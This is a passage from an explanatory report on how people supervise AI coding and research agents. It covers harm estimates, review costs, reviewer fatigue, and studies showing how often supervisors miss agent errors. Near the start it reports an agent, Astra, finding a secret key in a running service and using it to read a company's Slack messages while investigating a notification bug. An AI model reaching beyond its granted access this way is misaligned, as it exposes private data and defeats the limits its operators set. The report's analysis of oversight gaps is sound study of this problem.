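Both sides could be right. Astra's serious flags fell from 73 to 34, so total harm fell only if the average damage per violation rose by a factor of less than 2.1. OpenAI's severity scale is too coarse to show whether it did, because level 3 covers both deleting a few files and uploading a company's confidential data.

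To settle this, someone would have to run both generations on the same ordinary tasks, with the usual safeguards on, and estimate how much harm each violation did. Data on incidents from real use would also help if developers published the number of tasks they came from. In September, OpenAI began disclosing cases under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports covering the previous six months.

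Even a very large test could miss the worst violations. If none of the 54,218 simulated tasks contained a violation that would have cost $10 million, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, such violations would add about $550 to the expected harm of each task, more than five times what the online shop was willing to bear.

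The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting what the agent can reach, but withholding a password works only if the agent can't find another. In one of OpenAI's flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages.

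## How much freedom do people give agents today?

Developers can limit an agent by withholding passwords, approving each command or watching while it works. The most detailed record of how they use these controls is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, they could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and they examined a random sample of 998,481 of them.

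Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so Claude classified it. The results cover one company's models and mostly concern programmers, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls.

### Short turns and a few long ones

A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

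Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a check on Anthropic's figures from a company that sells engineering analytics rather than models. In Claude Code logs from spring 2026, the median turn lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Jellyfish's formula cannot give less than one minute, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's. The 94-minute figure doesn't establish that the longest turns had doubled since January, because the two companies observed different users and may have counted idle time differently.

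A long turn can also leave an agent alone for hours with very little work to do and almost nothing to decide. Among the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that checked something every ten minutes without producing any output.

Jellyfish classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. However, it measured supervision by the share of time the user was active, so time a developer spent silently reading the log did not count. The same amount of activity also makes up a smaller share of a longer stretch. For example, five minutes of typing is 50% of a ten-minute stretch but 5% of a 100-minute one.

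### From approving actions to watching

Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These two trends are compatible. A developer who must approve each command can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns off the approval prompts, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent before it finishes. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, though it adds that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

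The data are also consistent with a less reassuring explanation. Both rates are averages over many sessions, so the interruptions could come mainly from sessions that still required manual approval, while nobody watched the auto-approved ones. The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The auto-approve figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

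Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns.

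Developers' own accounts also suggest that many of them watch their agents work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% reported watching the output and intervening when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky command.

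The same survey suggests that a permission prompt often provides little supervision. Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. 21% often did so when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files, and 36% when it asked to use the internet or outside services. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to reconstruct an action they had approved without reading.

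On the public API, people were less involved in harder work. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic gives two likely reasons: approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It treats both percentages as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. However, the percentages exclude any review by customers after the agent had finished, because Claude couldn't see it.

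Only 0.8% of the API calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher, because one task can involve many calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 tool calls per task would average nearly one irreversible action per task.

### When the agent stops to ask

Agents also limit their own freedom by asking questions. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its requests increase faster than users' interruptions. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stops to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for a password or other access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

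Anthropic considers such stops an important kind of oversight, but they help only if they come at the right moments. Suppose an agent asks the shop's developer which of two layouts she prefers for an error message, then releases an untested tax fix without asking. Its question about the layout does nothing to prevent overcharging. Unnecessary questions may even do harm by adding to approval fatigue. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong times or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the results.

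In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Current agents don't always match these preferences. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes an agent that learns when to involve its user. It draws on a survey in which developers found that check-ins often didn't suit them and that the reason for an interruption could be unclear.

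How often an agent stops is a poor measure of supervision. It would be more useful to know what share of serious mistakes the agent asked about beforehand, and how often the answer changed what it did next.

### The claim of a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people grant them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI promotes a similar view, as does Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. All three companies earn more if customers delegate more, so the evidence deserves a close look.

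In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take people. The figures may not conflict at all, since an agent working seven times faster than a person would finish a task of that length in about 42 minutes.

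The longest turns also grew smoothly as new models came out. If capability alone determined how long people let agents run, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic therefore suspects that people were gradually learning to trust models that could already have done more. But users don't all switch to a new model on the same day, and the published curve is a seven-day average, so the effect of a release could be spread over weeks. The users and their tasks were also changing.

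When Jellyfish Research separated the data by model, it found that the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. Jellyfish says the new model extended how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the old model's range. The first people to try a new model are probably the most adventurous, so the spike may reflect their experiments more than a lasting change in trust.

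The best evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, because it records whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, and a better model could explain both changes even if staff were already using all of Claude's ability in August. Staff may also have learned to write clearer instructions, or split their work into shorter sessions, each needing fewer interventions. The success rate depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks were hard and which succeeded.

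An overhang means the same model would do just as well on the same tasks with more freedom. A company could test this directly by randomly assigning similar tasks to close or loose supervision and comparing both success rates and harm.

Harm matters because much of the apparent overhang may be sensible caution. The online shop already gives its agent as much freedom as the shop's limit on expected harm allows. The agent still looks underused to an outsider, because it gets 98% of tax fixes right but needs a reviewer.

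When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. Bounded and reversible actions reduce the damage from an error, and observable ones make errors easier to catch. Making a model more accurate would not by itself provide any of these properties.

### Some people trust agents much more than others

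The average level of freedom can hide the fact that some people give agents too little and others give too much. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. About half of the developers gave agents high autonomy for testing, and 39% did even for security and compliance.

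The survey gives little evidence that differences in stakes justify this, although they could, since one person's security work may be for a hobby project and another's for a hospital system. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved actions without close review more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action. Among people who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely.

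Developers who gave agents more autonomy also did not add safeguards to compensate. If anything, they reviewed approval requests less closely. The respondents came mostly from social media and a paid survey platform, and they reported their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, an agent's freedom seems to depend more on its user than on the kind of work.

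### Many agents for each person

Anthropic's study describes a person supervising one agent at a time, but by autumn 2026 many of OpenAI's researchers were running several. According to Infobae, each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

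Running time is not the same as useful work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes about an earlier version of the measure. In its September report, OpenAI counted each person's daily peak and included subagents, which are helpers started by another agent. If the newer figures use the same method, a researcher counted as having four agents may have started and be talking to only one of them.

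Even so, the time available to supervise each hour of agent work has fallen sharply. At 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, agents run for about 320 hours a week. A researcher who supervised them for a full 40-hour week would have 7.5 minutes for each of those hours, down from well over an hour in May. The heaviest users probably have much less, because they spend nearly ten times the median on agents. Fortune (2026) similarly describes a few people who are comfortable with many agents and a majority who use them sparingly and hesitantly.

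Running several agents at once can also take up time that people might have spent watching them. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft, which itself sells coding agents. Running three sessions at once was most common. Developers started extra agents while waiting for the first to finish, and one who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Others lost track of which session was working on what, or failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and a request for clarification provides no supervision until someone sees it.

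Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log and shows which agents need attention. In short coding exercises, 16 developers completed tasks 63% faster with it and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents, though a study this small could easily miss a modest improvement. The tool helped them keep track of the agents, but they still had to understand the work to correct it.

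Agents working with little supervision may produce more code than one person can read. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average. Long and colleagues cite a rate of 20 to 40 lines per minute for a focused reader, so checking all the code from one such turn would take about five to ten hours.

Many developers respond by having other agents do some of the checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated code review more extensively than any other part of supervision. Some read the code themselves only after agents had reviewed it several times, because they found that people and agents catch different kinds of error. They also kept some checks for themselves so they would still understand their own software.

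## What does supervision cost, and when is it worth paying for?

A developer who reads all 11,800 lines of code from one long, loosely supervised agent turn needs five to ten hours. If her time costs $150 an hour, the check costs between $750 and $1,500, so it is worth doing only if it prevents more damage than that. On average, a check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

As before, *p* is the error probability, *d* the detection rate and *L* the damage from an uncaught error. The new term, *c*, is the cost of one check. The left side is the average damage that a check prevents, assuming a caught error costs nothing to fix.

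If an uncaught error does $10,000 of damage and the developer finds half of the errors, reading all 11,800 lines pays only if at least 15% to 30% of such turns contain an error.

### How a better model can lead to larger losses

Suppose an old model gets 10% of small tasks wrong, each uncaught error costs $500, and a $30 check on each task finds 70% of the errors. Without checks, the company loses an average of $50 per task. With them, it pays $30 for the check and loses an average of $15 to missed errors, so checking is slightly cheaper at $45 per task.

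Then a new model cuts the error rate to 4%. On the same tasks, checking would cost $36 in total, compared with $20 for not checking, so the company stops checking. Encouraged by the results, the company gives the new model larger tasks, on which an uncaught error costs $5,000. A check now costs $150 because there is more to read, and it finds only half of the errors because they are harder to spot.

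| | Old model, small tasks | New model, small tasks | New model, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability (*p*) | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Damage per uncaught error (*L*) | $500 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | $30 | $30 | $150 |
| Expected cost per task with checking | $45 | $36 | $250 |
| Expected cost per task without checking | $50 | $20 | $200 |
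| Error rate above which checking pays | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6% |

Checking still costs more than it saves on the large tasks, but the expected cost per task has risen from $45 to $200. The company has a better model and does less checking, but it loses more on each task, even though it chose the cheaper option every time.

Whether the company loses more in total depends on how many tasks it delegates. If one large task replaces ten small ones, its total cost falls below the $450 that the small tasks used to cost, including checks. Damage from uncaught errors would still rise by a third, from $150 to $200, and would come in rarer, larger losses. If the company delegates as many large tasks as it once did small ones, the damage grows about thirteenfold.

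The formula also includes only the losses of whoever pays for the check. Suppose each error on a large task costs the company's customers another $5,000. A $150 check then prevents $200 of damage on average when customers' losses are included, but a company that considers only its own losses will skip it.

A limit on expected harm can likewise require a check that costs the company more than it saves. If the limit is $150 per task, the large tasks need a reviewer, who cuts expected damage from $200 to $100 but raises the company's total cost by $50. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper notes that cost can lead an organisation to skip checks it has the capacity to do.

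Fixing the errors a reviewer finds usually costs money too. If each fix costs *r*, checking is worthwhile only when *p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) exceeds *c*. For the old model, checking would lose money if each fix cost more than about $71. But an undetected error often needs the same fix later, when it may be harder to make. The cost of that later fix belongs in *L*, which makes early checking more worthwhile.

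False alarms also add to the cost, and they matter more as models improve. The new model gets 96 out of 100 tasks right. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of correct work will raise about five false alarms, while finding only two or three of the four real errors.

### A company that doubled its output

Companies rarely publish figures for *p*, *d* or *L*, but one software company's records show what happened to its reviews when agents began to write most of its code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

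The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. They found little sign that developers were splitting up work to game the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

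The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The total number of pull requests had also tripled, so roughly nine times as many received no human review as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may read code carefully and then approve it without comment, so the records don't measure exactly how much attention they gave it.

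The quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes within a week of merging AI-written code, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general.

This could mean that the dropped reviews were preventing little damage, either because they caught few serious errors or because the automated reviewers caught most of the same ones. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and the data don't include outages or security incidents. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

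The human reviews that remained took longer on AI-written code. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. They also drew 9% more human comments, though they needed no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds. Both results suggest that a given piece of AI-written code takes more effort to review.

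Supervision also delays changes while they wait for review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

The AI was still fairly cheap compared with a reviewer's time. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which comes to about $19 per pull request. At $150 an hour, that buys less than eight minutes of a reviewer's time.

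The company had many new code repositories and no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Open-source code review shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate stayed near 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI.

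That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may reflect how reviewers treat AI-written code less than it reflects who uses AI. The review rate fell below 30% for people who operate fleets of agents. But their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

### More code than finished software

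If people have to review and release what agents write, faster coding should produce a smaller increase in finished software than in code written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

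Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero it can't do so at all, as when a shoemaker has plenty of left shoes and few right ones. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage in which code *X* and human work *H* count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

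output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *X* to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, almost all further gains have to come from getting more done in the human part of the work or automating it.

The gap between commits and releases doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review, because developers also have to decide what to build, and one release can contain many more changes than it used to. Demand may be another limit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, where extra code may be either more or less useful.

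### When doing the job yourself is cheaper

The break-even formula applies to tasks that someone has already delegated. A developer can also avoid having to check an agent's work by doing the job herself, and in early 2025 this was often quicker. In a METR trial, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), counting the time developers spent instructing it and correcting its work.

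The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

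METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

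Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while waiting. This makes it hard to measure how much of a person's time supervision takes. An agent may run for an hour but need only five minutes of her attention, or it may interrupt her other work so often that she loses much more time than the minutes she spends supervising it.

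### Paying people to look for rare errors

So far we have treated the reviewer's detection rate as fixed, but people can choose how hard to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI gets more reliable. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets the argument out mathematically and extends it.

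In one model, an employer can't see how carefully a worker checks the AI's answer, so it pays her only if the final result is correct. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and a careful worker catches a share *q* of its errors, checking carefully raises her chance of being paid by only *p* × *q* compared with submitting the answer unread.

Suppose a reviewer is paid for each correct result, and a careful check takes effort she values at $10 and catches 70% of errors. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of payment by 7 percentage points. She will check only if each correct result earns her at least $143, since 7% of $143 is about $10. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the required payment rises to about $1,429, and nearly all of what she earns is for answers the AI would have got right anyway.

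The check also becomes less valuable to the employer as the error rate falls. If each uncaught error costs $10,000, careful checking prevents $700 of damage per task at the higher error rate and $70 at the lower one. The employer should therefore be willing to pay $143 for the check at the higher rate but not $1,429 at the lower one, even though the effort is worth only $10.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. They also prove that no other pay scheme based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target, avoids the problem. For a worker who cares only about her average pay, the cost must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, which increases much more slowly than 1/*p* but still without limit.

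According to Wharton, a company in this position may rationally delay adopting better AI, or use it without oversight and accept occasional failures. It may even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

The argument depends heavily on how the employer pays and what it can see. Most code reviewers earn a salary, and many care about the product and their reputation. Their employer can also see whether they asked questions or ran the code. The argument also leaves out fines. A large fine for each missed error could make checking worthwhile without a large payment for each correct answer, though few people would accept a job on those terms. The paradox therefore applies best to piecework such as data labelling, where workers are anonymous and their pay depends on accuracy.

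Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work and paying a bonus for each one the worker catches. Suppose the employer plants an error in 5% of tasks. A careful worker who catches 70% of them earns a bonus on 3.5% of tasks, so a bonus of about $286 is enough to cover her $10 of effort per task. The employer pays an average of $10 per task in bonuses, no matter how rarely the AI makes mistakes. The employer can also use the planted errors to measure the detection rate.

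But the planted errors must resemble real ones, or workers will learn to find only the fakes. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made before. Before release, anyone who plants errors in software would also have to remove the ones that reviewers miss. The researchers tested the scheme on simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as assumed in the model, so we don't yet know how well it works with real people.

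### Spending a reviewer's attention

Even a conscientious reviewer has limited attention. If she tires, each extra check makes the later ones less effective, a loss that her hourly wage doesn't include. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how this could affect someone who approves an agent's actions.

The simulation used 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting files, many chosen because they were hard to judge. A language model gave most of them a risk score, and simple rules scored the clear cases. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it reviewed until it reached its capacity. After that, its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

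With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send her the riskiest 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when she was sent everything. Running the low-risk actions automatically meant missing a few dangerous ones, but it left her more attentive to the rest.

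The simulation shows that more checking can be less safe if reviewers tire in this way. It doesn't show that they do, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches her worst performance after 65 reviews, so when she has to review everything, she handles nearly half of the actions at her worst. A real reviewer might tire more slowly, take a break or share the work with a colleague. Turan also labelled the actions himself, so the exact percentages shouldn't guide policy.

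When reviewers don't have time for every check that prevents more damage than it costs, a company should choose the checks that prevent the most damage per hour. In the invented example, where review costs $150 an hour, the $30 check on a small task takes 12 minutes and prevents $35 of damage with the old model, so five of them prevent $175 in an hour. The $150 check on a large task takes the full hour and prevents $100.

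Checking only the doubtful results can also save money when checking everything doesn't. Suppose the new model, which gets 4% of small tasks wrong, flags a fifth of its results as uncertain. Suppose also that 16% of the flagged results are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. If the company checks only the flagged results, its expected cost is $14.80 per task, compared with $20 for checking nothing and $36 for checking everything.

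*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) supports this approach with a fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost no benefit.

The savings depend on how well the agent's confidence separates its errors from its successes. The most accurate model in Princeton's GAIA tests barely did better than chance at this. If the flagged fifth of tasks had the same error rate as the rest, checking them would raise the expected cost from $20 to $23.20 per task.

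A company often knows more about how much damage an error would do than about where the next one will occur. With the online shop's original agent and reviewer, reviewing a spelling fix is worth at most $3, while reviewing a change to the card-payment code is worth up to $15,000.

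## Do supervisors catch the errors that remain?

Reviewing card-payment code is worth $15,000 if the reviewer finds three-quarters of the errors, but only $5,000 if she finds a quarter. In most experiments that count how many errors people find in AI systems' work, they find fewer than three-quarters.

### Why people stop looking

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described the problem long before language models existed, in work such as Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*. Later researchers called the tendency to monitor a dependable system too little "automation complacency". In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners.

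In the tax-fix example, if an agent gets 2% of fixes wrong, a reviewer who reads ten a day will receive about one wrong fix a week. After an upgrade cuts the error rate to 0.5%, she will receive about one a month. She also has other work to do, and each correct fix could make the next check seem less necessary.

The errors she misses make this worse. If she finds only four in ten of the wrong fixes, at the old error rate she notices one every two and a half weeks instead of one a week. The agent therefore looks more dependable to her than it is, which gives her a reason to check even less.

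People who use AI systems also describe checking less as they come to trust them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another began checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Checking less was sometimes sensible, since the interviewees did so when little was at stake. But several didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong.

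### Silent defects in short programs

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment to count the errors people miss. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in another two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the last two. The researchers told all the programmers that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

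The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers only 57%. The study included just six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

At a detection rate of 39%, the shop's original agent would cause expected harm of $122 per tax fix, above the $100 limit. At 57%, the expected harm would be $86.

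In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers checked the code beyond the required test, but their checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and was not. Across all 71 cases, programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35, and they misread that evidence in five of those.

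They also had little idea when they had missed the defect. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A manager could learn more from how long a review took than from the reviewer's confidence, as long as reviewers didn't know they were being timed.

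A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after an obvious one, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern is real, one task with correct code may be enough to make people complacent again.

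These rates may not hold at work. A third of the tasks had silent defects, which is far more than a supervisor would normally see, and people probably find a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. But the participants had little to lose, and some said they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. The rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

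Planted errors can be unrealistic too, although researchers can limit this by making them small. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of students working with AI-written code, most of the planted bugs were minor changes that resembled plausible mistakes.

### Wrong answers that look reasonable

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that an agent had made by itself. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. In each of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm used it or judged its work.

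In one task of the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, it couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

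In the last study, the researchers combined the best features into a new display and compared it with the standard one. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped people find errors faster, but those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the standard display.

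Participants rarely rejected a correct answer, so a rejection was good evidence that the answer was wrong. Approvals were much less informative. Half of all the answers were correct, compared with about two-thirds of those that participants approved. An organisation that records only that a person approved an answer therefore has limited evidence that the answer is correct.

These studies are small, and researchers have measured detection rates much less thoroughly than error rates. No task suite comparable to METR's measures how often supervisors notice a model's errors, so the online shop knows its agent's error rate better than its reviewer's detection rate.

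### What a supervisor needs in order to intervene

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowing what the system can do and how it fails, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when something goes wrong. They argue that companies concentrate on intervention, by adding pause buttons and approval prompts, because adding a prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

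The cases from the fruit-fly laboratory show how each component can fail, though there isn't a separate case for each. Observation failed when the agent used one fly to represent the whole group, because the finished output didn't show that it had done so. Knowledge was the weak point when labels could shift by one video frame, because only someone who knew that Python starts counting at 0 and MATLAB at 1 would think to check. Neither error gave anyone a reason to intervene during the run.

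The researchers argued longer about control, specifically how much of the scientific method to write into the agent's instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to choose the method itself and did slightly worse. For the detailed version, the scientists supplied intermediate steps and ready-made code, which the project's supervisor worried would "smuggle a solution" into the task. This version also cost more to run, contrary to the lead researcher's expectation. A scientist who specifies every step has close control but has already done much of the work she wanted to delegate.

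The laboratory was testing agents on benchmark tasks, and the team examined the logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. The cases therefore show how supervision can fail, but not how often. The programming experiment gives some idea of how often it fails, because its participants could read and run all the code. Most of them did not know which test would expose the defect.

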